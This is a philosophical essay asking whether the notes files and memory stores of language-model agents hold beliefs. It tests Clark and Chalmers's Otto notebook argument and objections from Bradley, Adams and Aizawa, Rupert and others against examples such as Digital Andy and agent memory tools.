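Fodor hypothesized that thinking takes place in an inner code that has a grammar. On this view, a thought has parts, as a sentence does, and its meaning depends on the parts and how they fit together. Mental processes are sensitive to this structure, so a mind that accepts "P and Q" can infer "P" because of the thought's form, whatever P and Q are about. Fodor used this to explain why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. He did not believe that the code was English or any other spoken language, partly because infants and animals can think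 without one.

Entries have a grammar, but it is difficult to find a process that responds to it. The harness copies text, adds up scores and replaces one string of characters with another, and it would do the same with strings of nonsense. Embedding search is not much more sensitive to grammar. "The client owes the designer £500" and "The designer owes the client £500" describe opposite debts, but they contain the same words and would probably get very similar vectors.

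So if anything in the agent is sensitive to the structure of these sentences, it is the model. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that a model turns each token into a vector, then updates that vector over many layers using the tokens that came before. For example, the vector for "sat" might come to reflect that it was a cat that sat. They hypothesize that a model represents the world in its activations, the temporary patterns of activity inside the network while it processes text. They say that their main interest is not the text a model produces.

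Simon Goldstein co-wrote both papers, which are consistent because one is about models and the other is about agents with a model inside. Together they imply that when the agent reads its notes, it has two representations of the deadline, a sentence in the file and a pattern of activity in the network. It isn't obvious that the sentence is the thought. If the designer had a sticky note on her monitor that said "Invoices: 15th", she would read it, understand it and act on it, but nobody would conclude that the note itself was one of her thoughts.

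The renaming test also counts against English as the agent's language of thought. Replacing "due" with "g17" throughout made no difference to the symbolic program, but after the same change the agent's model could no longer reliably interpret the entries. An entry therefore needs a reader that can already represent its meaning. If the agent has a language of thought in Fodor's sense, the better candidate is whatever code the model uses to represent such meanings, though the model may not use a code with a grammar.

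Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could reply, with good reason, that the sticky note is the wrong comparison. The designer can also keep the deadline in her head, but the agent's model can't keep it anywhere once the context window is gone. If the agent concludes on Monday that the client is strict about deadlines and uses that conclusion on Friday, the conclusion was stored in between only as an English sentence. The same often happens within a single task, when a model writes out a step of reasoning and then reads it as input to the next.

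We can also test from outside whether the whole agent, including the model, is sensitive to structure. We can give it the two sentences about the £500 and see whether it drafts an invoice in one case and a payment in the other. If it does so reliably for many such pairs, the whole agent responds to grammar even though its software for storing and finding entries doesn't. This wouldn't establish Fodor's hypothesis, which is about how the processing works as well as its results. But it would support the more modest claim that the agent uses English to keep its conclusions and pass them on to itself.

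### Functionalism

Functionalists identify a mental state by its role in a larger system. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say, this doesn't settle whether agents have beliefs until someone specifies the role. Hilary Putnam's early version identified mental states with the states of an abstract computing machine, which allows for artificial believers. Psychofunctionalists take the role from the scientific theory of human cognition. Their view may well rule out beliefs in agents, whose internal workings are so unlike ours, though critics call the view chauvinistic for this reason.

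David Lewis's version is the most favourable to the argument. Lewis collects the platitudes of everyday psychology, replaces words such as "belief" and "desire" with variables, and looks for states that are related as the platitudes describe. The states that fill the place of "belief" are beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this theory predicts "more or less directly" that language model agents can have beliefs, because designers meant the sentences in the agents' files to work according to these platitudes.

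But a designer's intention doesn't guarantee the result. The programmer of a harness decides when an entry goes into the context window and what heading goes above it. How the model then uses the entry depends on its weights, which nobody programmed line by line. An entry under the heading "Facts about the client" functions as a belief only if the model uses it as one, for instance by relying on it when planning and dropping it when the client says it is wrong.

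### Bradley's objections

Bradley (2025), in *Cognitive representation and AI wellbeing*, replies to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini. He argues that both the behaviour and the architecture of language agents raise doubts about whether they have the relevant kind of mental states. The details that follow come from a summary of his paper by the company OwnYourAI, *A Critical Examination of AI Wellbeing Claims in Language Agents*, so the wording is not Bradley's.

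On behaviour, Bradley objects that the characters in the town don't act enough like people with the beliefs in their files. John Lin is married according to his file, but his odd behaviour and stilted conversation don't fully support the idea that he *believes* he is. Bradley thinks it is simpler to treat him as a fictional character. Park and colleagues had noticed the stilted conversation themselves. John's wife Mei would greet him formally, ask politely about his day and finish by telling him it was good talking to him as always.

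The best reply is that Bradley picked a hard case and an old model. Believing that you are married involves many dispositions, some of them emotional, while believing that invoices are due on the 15th involves few. John Lin ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, and agents in 2026 are far more capable, so his odd behaviour is weak evidence about them. This reply doesn't rule out the fictional alternative, though. A better model would also write a more convincing John Lin, so we should expect smoother behaviour on either hypothesis. A stronger point against the fictional alternative is that the designer's agent sends real reminders about real invoices, and its mistakes have consequences outside any story.

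Bradley's objection to the architecture uses a thought experiment of Ned Block's. Block imagined a gigantic lookup table, now known as Blockhead, that could pass for a person without any thinking. *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior* describes it as storing the first few minutes of all likely routes in a conversation. Bradley points out that Park and colleagues' design treats the model as a black box. If we replaced the model with a table that gave the same output as the model for every input, the files, the harness and the agent's behaviour would stay the same. Most people would say that an agent driven by a table has no beliefs, so its files and behaviour can't be enough for belief.

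This is his most serious objection for anyone who identifies beliefs with entries. The sentence about the 15th is still legible in the Blockhead agent, and it still has an effect, because deleting it would send the system to a different row of the table. It may even meet Smith's two clauses. If the agent still believes nothing, then the entry can be a belief only if the right kind of system reads it.

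One answer is that Blockhead couldn't exist. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible inputs of just 100 tokens, and the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. The thought experiment survives this objection because it only needs the table to be conceivable, but the numbers do show that real models, with their limited number of weights, must use a more compact method than a lookup table.

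Research on the model's internal states gives a better answer. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a small language model that other researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Separate classifiers, given only the model's activations, identified whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite studies in which a model's output depended on such internal states, which a lookup table lacks. Bradley asks for this kind of evidence, but it concerns the model, so it defends the claim that the agent has beliefs by making the file less central to them. Goldstein and Levinstein think it is still unsettled whether models have the stable dispositions to act that belief also requires.

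Other philosophers would reject Bradley's starting point. A strict dispositionalist can accept that the Blockhead agent has beliefs, since it has all the right dispositions. Cappelen and Dever (2025) hold that sophisticated language models have beliefs, and in *Going Whole Hog* they object in general to arguments that start from low-level computational details. Neither position gives the stored sentence a special status.

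In the last objection, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini worry that their argument would also attribute beliefs to fictional characters. A novelist might give her characters complete sets of beliefs and desires and then work out, step by step, what each would do. The characters would seem to have states with the right roles, but they don't really believe anything. To exclude them, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that something has beliefs of its own only if its behaviour can be explained without citing someone else's mental states about that behaviour. They give the example of a marionette, which we don't credit with beliefs, however lifelike its movements, because explaining each movement requires citing the puppeteer's mental states about it.

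Bradley raises a dilemma for this condition. If a god or somebody running a simulation had planned everything we do, we would presumably still have beliefs, so the condition would be false. If we keep it anyway, it may exclude language agents, because their designers wrote their initial beliefs and desires much as a novelist writes a character's.

The second half can be answered fairly well, because the condition is about mental states that concern the particular behaviour. Park and colleagues wrote that John Lin loves his family, but they had no opinion about what he would say at breakfast on the second day. Likewise, nobody planned the designer's reminder on the 12th. The first half is harder to answer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini probably have to weaken the condition, perhaps so that it excludes only things whose behaviour has no explanation in terms of their own inner states.

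The language model is a more immediate candidate for the puppeteer than the designers are. If the model represents what John Lin would do next, and John's behaviour follows from that representation, then the model is to John as a novelist is to a character. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can avoid this objection by counting the model as part of John, as their comparison with the cerebral cortex suggests. Their argument therefore depends on what counts as part of the agent.

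### Models as parts of larger systems

Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher, also considers the boundaries of the system, but more sceptically. In *Talking about Large Language Models* (2024), he warns that conversation with these models creates an illusion of being with a thinking creature. A bare model predicts which words are likely to come next. He argues that knowing "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is not the same as knowing that Burundi is to the south of Rwanda. A belief about the world, in the full sense of the word, requires the ability to update it in the light of evidence from the world, and a model on its own has no way to gather that evidence.

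Shanahan allows that talk of belief becomes more appropriate as engineers embed the model in a larger system that can consult outside sources, take in images or act on its surroundings, because such a system has more ways to detect its errors. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) is more permissive. It treats belief as less demanding than conscious experience, and it takes our everyday habit of attributing beliefs to language models as a reason to think they have them, though further evidence could defeat that reason.

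Memory stores that look alike on disk can differ by Shanahan's standard. The website agent's note says that the test database resets every Sunday night. If the agent checks the database on Monday and finds last week's data still there, it can correct the note. Another agent might only answer questions from a company handbook, with no way to check whether the handbook is right or to change it. By this standard, the handbook's sentences are hardly better candidates for beliefs of that agent than an encyclopaedia's sentences are for beliefs of the encyclopaedia.

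## Otto's notebook and the conditions for belief outside the head

The website agent's note about the database is in a file, outside the model. Some people would say this alone rules it out as a belief, because beliefs are in the head. The best-known argument against this view, from Clark and Chalmers's *The Extended Mind* (1998), concerns two people on their way to a museum.

Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere. He writes down what he learns and looks it up when he needs it. He hears about the same exhibition, finds the museum's address in his notebook, and walks there too.

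Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, and that the entry was part of his belief. An extended belief is a dispositional belief that is partly made up of something outside the body, as Otto's is on their account.

### The argument

Clark and Chalmers start with the computer game Tetris, in which shapes fall down the screen and the player has to fit them into gaps. Rotating a shape by 90 degrees takes about a second in the imagination and about 0.3 seconds on the screen with a button, including the time to choose the button. Players often press the button to find out whether the shape fits. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes just as the button does. We would count the implant's rotations as part of her thinking, so they see no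 good reason to exclude the button's.

They generalise this into a rule. Suppose that a part of the world does something which, if it went on in the head, we would readily call part of a cognitive process. Then it is part of a cognitive process where it is. Clark, in *Memento's Revenge*, calls this the parity principle and describes it as a rule of thumb. With its help, the argument about Otto goes roughly as follows:

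1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it, because information in her memory was ready to guide what she did.
2. Stored information counts as a belief because of the role it plays, and being outside the head doesn't disqualify it (the parity principle, applied to beliefs).
3. The entry in Otto's notebook plays the same role for Otto as the information in Inga's memory plays for her.
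4. So Otto also believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, and the entry was part of that belief.

Only the third step needs defending. One could instead say that Otto at first believed only that the address was in his notebook, and formed a belief about the street when he read it. Clark and Chalmers answer that this complicates the explanation without improving it. Otto uses the notebook all day, so explanations of nearly everything he does would need an extra clause about it, whereas nobody explains Inga's walk by citing her beliefs about her memory. They also imagine a Twin Otto, who is identical to Otto inside the skin but once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. He walks to 51st Street, and the natural explanation is that he believes the museum is there.

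In *The Narrow Mind*, Gertler gives a similar version of the argument and accepts that it is valid, but she rejects the assumption that stored beliefs like Inga's are strictly part of the mind.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares the storage that a harness adds, such as logs and facts that the agent retrieves when relevant, to a notebook, and contrasts it with the long-term knowledge in the weights. In this comparison, the weights correspond to Inga's memory. But Inga clearly has beliefs, and it isn't obvious that a model does. Even if the designer's agent had learned the client's deadline in training, it would be an open question whether the agent believed it. The Otto argument can't settle this, because it starts from people who clearly have beliefs and concerns only where those beliefs can be. For agents, it supports only the conclusion that if a model can believe things because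 of what is in its weights, then being in a file doesn't rule an entry out as a belief.

### Four features of Otto's notebook

Not everything that Otto could look up is something he believes. Clark and Chalmers list four features of the notebook that make the word "belief" fit so well:

- Regular use. When the notebook would be relevant, Otto rarely acts without consulting it.
- Easy access. He can get at the information without difficulty.
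- Automatic endorsement. When he reads an entry, he takes it to be true without further checks.
- Past endorsement. He consciously accepted the information at some point, and it is in the notebook because he did.

In "The Extended Mind", Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's notebook that support counting its entries as his beliefs. He consults it regularly, he can easily get information from it, he automatically trusts what he finds there, and he consciously endorsed that information in the past. They are unsure whether belief requires the last feature, since people may pick up beliefs through subliminal perception or through tampering with their memories. They say that the other three certainly play a crucial role.

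Readers have often treated the list as a definition. Kenneth Aizawa, a critic of the extended mind, called the features necessary and sufficient conditions in his Brains Blog post *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment*. Chalmers replied in the comments that they were neither. He said the features make Otto's case a clear one, and a similar case that lacks several of them is less clear. He thought it "usually pretty hopeless" to look for strict conditions. He compared belief to games. Certain features help make Monopoly a game, but ring-a-roses can lack them and be a game for other reasons. Likewise, someone who has never thought about whether kangaroos can fly still believes that they can't, partly because this follows from their other beliefs.

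If an agent's store lacks one of the four features, its entries may still be beliefs. Having all four might not be enough to make them beliefs, either. Gertler, for example, describes a demon that controls a woman's thoughts and seems to meet all four conditions. The features are most useful for comparing stores with Otto's notebook and with each other.

### Remembering something without believing it

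Aizawa objected to the endorsement requirement. He imagined a man called Dotto, who is normal except that he never trusts or relies on the names that come to mind when he sees people's faces, even though they are always right. Aizawa argued that these names are obviously memories, but wouldn't be if endorsement were necessary.

The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf replied that Dotto does remember the names but doesn't believe them. On his view, a memory is only a retrievable trace of information, while a belief also requires the person to take the information as true when they retrieve it. People remember plenty that they don't take to be true. Aizawa then imagined a man who trusts his memory for faces until an article wrongly persuades him not to. He said the man surely has the same memories before and after reading it. That's right, but Weiskopf can agree and add that the man now has fewer beliefs.

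Weiskopf's distinction is useful because engineers call nearly everything an agent stores "memory". Suppose the designer's agent retrieves "The client's invoices are due on the 15th" and writes, "I have a note that says the 15th, but it's a year old, so I'll check with the client first." The store has worked as a memory, but at that moment the agent doesn't believe the invoices are due on the 15th, or at least isn't treating the date as settled. If it had scheduled a reminder for the 12th without checking, the same entry would be a much better candidate for a belief.

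Chalmers explained that by endorsement he and Clark meant, more or less, occurrent belief. Aizawa thought this might make the third feature trivial, but Chalmers saw no problem, because occurrent belief can help explain dispositional belief. That seems right for Otto, since nobody doubts that he believes what he reads in his notebook when he reads it. For an agent, somebody first has to show that the model can believe a sentence in its context window. Experimenters can more easily test a weaker condition, whether the agent reasons from the entry and acts on it without questioning it.

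### How agents' stores compare with the notebook

The table uses "endorsement" in this weaker sense.

| Store | Regular use | Easy access | Automatic endorsement | Past endorsement | Similarity to Otto's notebook |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's own notes | Yes, if every job begins with them | Yes, while they are short | Likely, but needs testing | Yes, for notes written as fact | Close |
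| Automatic memory records | Differs from entry to entry | Only if the harness's search finds the entry | Likely, but needs testing | Doubtful | Partial |
| Document collection | For some questions | Depends on the search | Depends on the document | Usually not | Slight, with exceptions |
| Open web search | Occasional | Takes several steps | Shouldn't be | No | Very slight |

The agent's own notes come closest to meeting the conditions. The website agent reads its thirty lines at the start of every job, so they are easy to access and regularly used. It also wrote the line about the database because it had worked out why the tests failed, which looks like past endorsement. Only some entries meet these conditions. The agent never endorsed a guess or a plan in the same file as fact, and it doesn't regularly use a line that it never reaches, deep in a long file. If the designer changes "15th"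 to "20th" in her agent's notes by hand, the agent will probably act on the new date even though it never accepted it. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe an entry that somebody had tampered with, and leave the question open.

Past endorsement is harder to find when records are saved automatically. Suppose a user orders a vegetarian meal for her sister, and a later model call saves "The user is vegetarian". The user never said so, and the model that talked to her may never have drawn that conclusion. The missing endorsement needn't rule out belief, given the doubts about this fourth feature. Access is a bigger problem. In Clark's telling, Otto checks the notebook before saying that he doesn't know something. An agent whose harness searches on its behalf may say "I don't know" because the search missed the record, and it may have no way to look again. Clark and Chalmers say that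 information is less clearly part of someone's beliefs if that person often answers "I don't know" without consulting it.

The agent has never read most of the text in a document collection, let alone accepted it. But Clark and Chalmers allow that "information in certain files on my computer may qualify". If the designer's agent checks the same page of tax rates before every invoice and always applies what it finds, that page resembles Otto's notebook much more than the rest of the collection does.

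Clark and Chalmers thought in 1998 that the web would probably fail on several counts, unless the person was unusually reliant on computers, good with them and trusting. An agent in 2026 easily meets the first two conditions, but trust is still a problem, because an agent that accepted every page it found would be easy to fool. In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark also excludes Google on a phone over trust, since people don't automatically endorse what it returns. If developers get agents to check web pages before relying on them, the pages will become even worse candidates for the agent's beliefs.

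None of the features requires a store to work like human memory. In Power's 2006 short story *The Notebook*, Otto has a laptop instead of the notebook. Inga points out that its entries don't fade. Otto says his nephew could install a program to wipe the ones he never searches for, so that it would be just like anyone's memory, and Inga asks what the point would be. Codex does something similar for practical reasons, leaving out stored memories that have gone unused for too long.

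### Digital Andy

Clark helped to test the comparison between Otto and a language model. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) built Digital Andy, a system that answers questions about Clark's philosophy. They split 58 of his publications, nearly a million words, into 7,931 paragraphs and, separately, into 1,086 longer sections. When someone asks a question, an app uses embeddings to find the closest 20 paragraphs or 5 sections and adds them to the prompt. The model was a version of gpt-3.5-turbo, so the results are little evidence of how well current models would do.

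They asked 20 questions under four conditions:

- with retrieved paragraphs;
- with retrieved sections;
- without retrieval, under the standard instruction to be a helpful assistant;
- without retrieval, under the instruction that Digital Andy gets, which tells the model to impersonate Clark.

At first the results resemble the cases of Otto with and without his notebook. In the third condition the model said it wasn't familiar with "wideware", one of Clark's terms, and answered "Who is Otto?" with a remark about the Germanic origins of the name. With retrieval it answered both correctly. It answered a further question, about Clark's cat Lolo, correctly only when the search retrieved paragraphs. The search over sections returned no passage that mentioned her, probably because the embedding of a long section blurs such details.

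However, in the fourth condition the model was told to impersonate Clark but given no retrieved text, and it also got wideware and Otto right. It had presumably seen Clark's work, or writing about it, in training. So when Digital Andy answers correctly, the answer may have come from the weights, with the store adding nothing. Otto's notebook isn't redundant in this way, because we assume that the address isn't in his brain, or at least that he can't retrieve it from there.

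The result also shows that information about wideware was in the weights all along, even though the model answered under the ordinary prompt that it didn't know the word. Clark and Chalmers say they would hesitate to credit someone with a belief if she could retrieve the information only with great effort or a psychotherapist's help. Knowledge that comes out only when the model is told to be Andy Clark seems to raise the same doubt. Information in the weights isn't automatically easier to access than information in a good notes file.

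Smart and colleagues call this the redundancy problem, and they don't think a second source alone rules out belief outside the head. Suppose Inga remembers the museum's address but uses a notebook anyway. If the notebook guides her, it plays the same role as Otto's does. It wouldn't play that role if she read it but then relied on her memory instead. Mainen's *The Library Theorem* (2026) similarly holds that a model that "already knows" the answer and bypasses its files isn't an extended system.

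Smart and colleagues give some reasons to think that Digital Andy was using what it retrieved. Its answers differed from those in the fourth condition and were better overall. For example, the model connected the "Dark Room Problem" with predictive processing (Clark's theory that the brain constantly predicts its input) only when it had retrieval. But they judged the answers informally, from one response per question in each condition. As they recognise, a store of unpublished facts would be a better test, because the weights couldn't supply the answers, just as the designer's agent couldn't get the client's deadline from its weights.

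They nevertheless conclude that Digital Andy isn't an extended system, for a different reason. Otto decides to open his notebook, but in Digital Andy the app runs the search, adds the passages to the prompt and calls the model, which only receives what the app gives it. They ask why the app should be an extension of the model, when the model could just as well be an extension of the app. This is the view of Smart, the lead author, and they note in a footnote that the three of them disagree about how much the problem matters. They add that the problem doesn't arise for newer systems in which the model chooses when to search.

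This reason seems weak when applied to memory. Names and addresses often come to Inga without any decision to recall them. In Claude Code, the harness automatically loads line 40 of the notes index, but the model has to look for line 240. By Smart's standard, an entry on line 240 would be a better candidate for extended belief than one on line 40, even though the entry on line 40 better meets the conditions of regular use and easy access. The problem also arises only if we take Digital Andy to be the model alone, but the paper first uses the name for the model together with the retrieved text. If the agent includes its harness, the agent does start the search.

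In another footnote, Smart and colleagues say it is "far from clear" that Digital Andy has beliefs or knowledge, and they suggest that doubtful readers think of the retrieval as extended computation instead. Even if their verdict had been positive, it wouldn't have shown that the stored passages were beliefs.

### Does fast access make a store part of the agent?

Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, propose a more precise test. They interpret easy access, and the part of regular use that requires the store to be always available, as a limit on delay. A store that runs inside the agent's own program responds in about 100 microseconds, while one reached over the internet takes about 110 milliseconds, roughly a thousand times as long. A step of the model's reasoning takes about a second. They say the fast store is eligible to be part of the agent's working memory, whereas the slow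 one is an outside service that the agent consults. Whether an eligible store becomes part of the agent depends on whether the harness makes the agent use it.

They give a formula for the number of lookups an agent can afford per step:

lookups per step = β / (1 − β) × r / c

Here r is the time a reasoning step takes, c is the time one lookup takes, and β is the largest share of the total time that memory may take. With r at one second and β at 10%, a lookup time of 110 milliseconds allows 0.11 × 1 / 0.11, or about one lookup per step. The fast store allows about 950 lookups per step, including the time to compute an embedding locally.

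In Khan and Lipizzi's main experiment, two small GPT-5 models worked through 24 security alerts, half of which were reworded repeats of earlier ones. The models could see only the last few exchanges. Before each investigation, code checked the store for an earlier investigation of the same problem and blocked the new one if it found one. Each turn covered six alerts and allowed 100 milliseconds in total for lookups. Only the delay added to each lookup varied. With no added delay, the agents never repeated an investigation. With 30 milliseconds added, they repeated about 4 of the possible 12, and with 110 milliseconds added, they repeated 7.2 on average.

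The last figure follows largely from the design, since a single lookup took 110 milliseconds and only 100 were available. Khan and Lipizzi say that the slower store gave the same correct answers and that the harm came from missed checks. When the harness fetched the store's contents once at the start of each turn, the agents repeated only about 0.5 investigations, nearly as few as with the fast store. So speed mattered because it limited how often the code could check, and a different harness mostly removed the problem. Khan develops the store they tested, though they openly report this result against it.

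Speed works less well as a test for belief. Clark and Chalmers had already considered Inga's friend Lucy, whose memory is poorly connected to the rest of her mind. She is slower to recall the address, but she clearly believes that the museum is on 53rd Street. Otto's notebook is slower still, because finding a page takes seconds. Khan and Lipizzi accept that their formula makes the notebook long-term memory rather than working memory, but long-term memory is where we would expect a dispositional belief to be. If an agent takes a tenth of a second to retrieve the client's deadline and then acts on it, the delay is no reason to deny that the agent has a belief about the deadline.

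A fast store isn't enough either. In another of their tasks, agents planning a trip saved a traveller's requirements in the fast store but read it only once, when the traveller asked for a list at the end. That search returned eight entries, many of them duplicates, so three of the four models recalled an average of 4 or fewer of the 5 requirements, although the store had lost nothing. Khan and Lipizzi conclude that endorsement depends on how the harness is set up. They say it is built into the security agents, because the code checks the store before every investigation and acts on the result.

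But an agent can obey an entry without endorsing it in Chalmers's sense. The code blocks a repeated investigation whatever the model has concluded, and without the code the models recognised only about 5 of the 12 repeats. Like a hook in Claude Code, such code can make an agent act on a stored fact every time without the model reading the entry or taking it to be true.

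## Objections to extended belief, tested on software agents

Critics of the Otto example were thinking of people with paper notebooks. Some of their objections rest on facts about people, such as how their memory fades, and may not apply to a program that reads files. Other objections are harder to answer for a program than for Otto.

### Looking up the address

Clark and Chalmers reject the suggestion that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook until he looks it up, because this view would add an unnecessary step to explanations of nearly everything he does.

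This objection applies to an agent only if the agent has a separate belief about its files, and often it has none. For example, if Claude Code's harness has already loaded the part of the notes index that contains the invoice deadline, the model doesn't look the deadline up and needs no belief about where it is stored. A critic can still say that the agent believes nothing about the deadline until the line is in the context window, but the same reasoning would imply that Inga has no belief about the address until she remembers it.

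The objection fits better when the model has to fetch the entry. Suppose the model reads "Client deadlines: see clients.md" on line 12 of the index, then opens that file and finds that the deadline is the 15th. This does involve two steps, but the supposed belief about where the deadlines are is also a line in a file. If the agent believed that line before the job began, then a stored sentence can be a belief. If it didn't, then the agent had no beliefs about its files between jobs either. Otto presumably remembers that he has a notebook, whereas a model with Anthropic's memory tool learns from an instruction in its prompt that it has notes.

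Clark and Chalmers's reply is weaker for agents, though, because here the extra clause is useful. When an agent misses a deadline, an engineer wants to know whether the search failed or the model opened the wrong file, and "it believed the invoices were due on the 15th" leaves that out.

Gertler's version of the objection doesn't depend on Otto having a belief about the notebook. The notebook affects where Otto walks only by changing what he occurrently believes. If Twin Otto, whose notebook says 51st Street, misreads his own handwriting as "53rd", he walks to 53rd Street. So if we hold Otto's occurrent beliefs fixed, the notebook makes no difference to where he goes.

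This is even clearer for the text a model produces. Given the same weights, context window and random choices, the model writes the same thing whatever the file contains. But Inga's memory also guides her walk by way of what she recalls, and Gertler accepts that the objection applies to Inga's stored belief as much as to Otto's. Agents give Gertler a clearer example, but it doesn't count against files in particular.

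Harness code that acts on an entry without the model reading it is an exception. Gertler describes a similar case, in which Otto copies his notes into a robot, and the robot follows them and hits his knee, making his leg shoot out. If the robot's information is among Otto's beliefs and beliefs can cause behaviour directly, the kick seems to count as something Otto did. That is hard to accept, which is a reason not to treat everything a harness does with a stored fact as the agent acting on a belief.

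### Coupling and borrowed meaning

Adams and Aizawa (2001), in *The bounds of cognition*, argue that cognition does not in fact take place outside the body. They accept that the skull is not an important boundary in itself, and that cognition could have been like digestion in some spiders, which inject enzymes into their prey and so digest it outside their own bodies.

Adams and Aizawa argue, in part, that being connected to a process doesn't make something part of it. The metal strip in a thermostat expands as the room warms, and this controls the heater, but the expansion doesn't spread to the heater or the room. The kidneys filter blood that the heart pumps to them, but the heart does no filtering. Adams and Aizawa recognise that Clark and Chalmers also claim that what happens outside the head is the same kind of process as what happens inside it. They think this is plainly false of Otto,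 who has to pick up the notebook, turn the pages and read, whereas Inga does none of these things when she remembers.

An agent that loads its notes automatically has no such extra steps. The deadline arrives in the context window as text, like the user's question and the results of the agent's commands, so there is no contrast between remembering and perceiving. Using the memory tool is more like Otto's page-turning, because the model has to write a request and read the reply. In both cases, copying a file is nothing like what the network does with the text afterwards. Adams and Aizawa could say that any cognition begins only when the model reads, which seems about as plausible as the same claim about Otto.

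Adams and Aizawa's other argument is that cognition must involve non-derived content, meaning content that doesn't depend on convention. The words in Otto's notebook have derived content, because they mean what they do through conventions among English speakers. But no convention makes a state of your brain part of the thought that the cat is on the mat.

Philosophers disagree about where non-derived content comes from. Fred Dretske holds that a state means X if its function within the system is to indicate X. Fodor holds, roughly, that a symbol means X if a law connects Xs to the symbol and anything else that triggers the symbol does so only because of that law.

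Clark defends the Otto case by imagining Martians whose brains store exact images of text they have seen, so that they can read it later. We would count the images as part of a Martian's memory, although the letters have only conventional meaning. Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, say that they never required cognitive states to consist entirely of non-derived content. But if a cognitive state can include some conventional symbols, Otto's notes can't be excluded just because they are conventional. Menary (2010), in *The holy grail of cognitivism*, adds that derived and non-derived representations differ only in how they get their content, as Adams and Aizawa concede, and concludes that the distinction doesn't matter for cognition. That conclusion may not follow, since how a state gets its meaning could matter to whether anything is thinking, but Adams and Aizawa still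 need to explain why it does.

Otto's thoughts, unlike his notes, don't have borrowed meaning. But the model that reads an agent's notes file learned from text that people wrote, so its internal states may have borrowed their meaning too. If they did, the objection rules out cognition in the whole agent. Adams and Aizawa would accept that, since they say that even a computer running the program of the human mind would lack cognition unless its states met the conditions for non-derived content. But the objection would then give us no reason to deny beliefs to the notes file while attributing them to the weights.

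It isn't obvious that the model's states have only borrowed, or derived, content. A child learns the word "invoice" from other people, but it doesn't follow that her later thoughts about invoices have only derived content. Writing has derived content because people assign meanings to the marks, but nobody assigned meanings to the patterns of activity inside a model. Training produced those patterns because they helped to predict text. Researchers have to discover what the patterns track by experiment, as with the small network whose activity matched the squares of an Othello board. On a theory like Dretske's, training might well give such a state the function of indicating something. It is less clear whether the state would indicate that payment is due on the 15th or only that certain words are likely to come next.

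If the model's states have content of their own, the agent is in Otto's position, and the replies made for him apply. The objection from derived meaning is therefore weaker against an agent's store than against Otto's notebook, although it also raises a doubt about whether the rest of the agent has content of its own, which nobody doubts in Otto's case.

### The details of human memory

Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, compares notebooks with psychologists' findings about memory. In one kind of experiment, people learn a list of couples, such as John and Sally. The experimenter then tells them that everyone has divorced and remarried, and John is now with Mary. People learn the new couples more slowly than the old ones because the old pairs interfere, an effect psychologists call negative transfer. Someone who writes both lists in a notebook and reads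 from the second should not have this trouble.

People also remember material better when they produce it themselves. Samuel Bobrow and Gordon Bower had one group read sentences such as "The cow chased the ball", while another group made up sentences to link the same pairs of words. The second group did better when given a word such as "cow" and asked for its partner. Rupert sees no reason to expect a difference if both groups could consult written lists.

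He concludes that internal memory and notebooks are different kinds of thing for the purposes of science. He thinks a category of "memory" broad enough to cover both would explain very little.

Clark replies that Otto's notebook only has to play the coarse role of memory, keeping information ready to guide action. If we met aliens who remembered their own sentences no better than other people's, we wouldn't conclude that they had no memories. *In Defense of Extended Functionalism* (Wheeler 2010) also starts from functionalism.

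Mark Sprevak argued in 2009 that if the role that defines belief is coarse enough to include such aliens, far too many things count as beliefs. If an alien could have a book's text stored in its head from birth and count as believing it, then a person who picks up the same book should believe everything in it before reading a page. He took this as a reason to doubt functionalism. Rupert raises a similar objection using telephone directory enquiries. Otto can always reach the operator, gets numbers easily and trusts what he hears. The service therefore shares three of the four features of his notebook, and by those three he already believes every listed number. The fourth feature, past endorsement, would exclude the numbers he has never heard. But then what counts as a belief depends on what Otto's own mind has accepted, and Rupert thinks this makes the notebook look like a tool the mind uses.

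The details of human memory matter much less for an agent, because there is no reason to expect its memory to work like a person's, and programmers can imitate those details anyway. Rupert cites evidence that much of the data on human forgetting fits power functions, which fall quickly at first and then more and more slowly. If the exponent is −0.5, a value measured at one hour halves by the fourth hour and halves again by the sixteenth. The recency score in Park and colleagues' simulated town instead halves at regular intervals. A programmer could swap one formula for the other in a line of code, and nobody would think the change turned the entries into beliefs.

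Something like negative transfer might even appear unintentionally. Rupert's subject puts the first list aside, but many agent stores keep old and new entries together, so a search for John's wife may return both Sally and Mary. The resulting mistake would resemble a human one, but its cause would be a search that can't distinguish current entries from old ones.

Sprevak's worry, however, is more serious for agents. Engineers can connect an agent to a forty-thousand-page wiki in seconds, and the agent may then search it for every question. On a coarse enough account of belief, the agent immediately believes everything in the wiki, and stops believing it when somebody changes a setting. Requiring past endorsement would exclude most of the wiki and keep the notes that the model wrote as fact. But that requirement again makes the model's acceptance decisive, which raises Rupert's point about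 Otto's mind for the agent too.

### Entries that stay the same when the facts change

Åsa Wikforss argues that belief, as everyday psychology understands it, involves much more than the four features of Otto's notebook. Weiskopf (2008), in *Patrolling the mind's boundaries*, argues that the notebook lacks the integration of ordinary beliefs. When one of our beliefs changes, related ones normally change with it.

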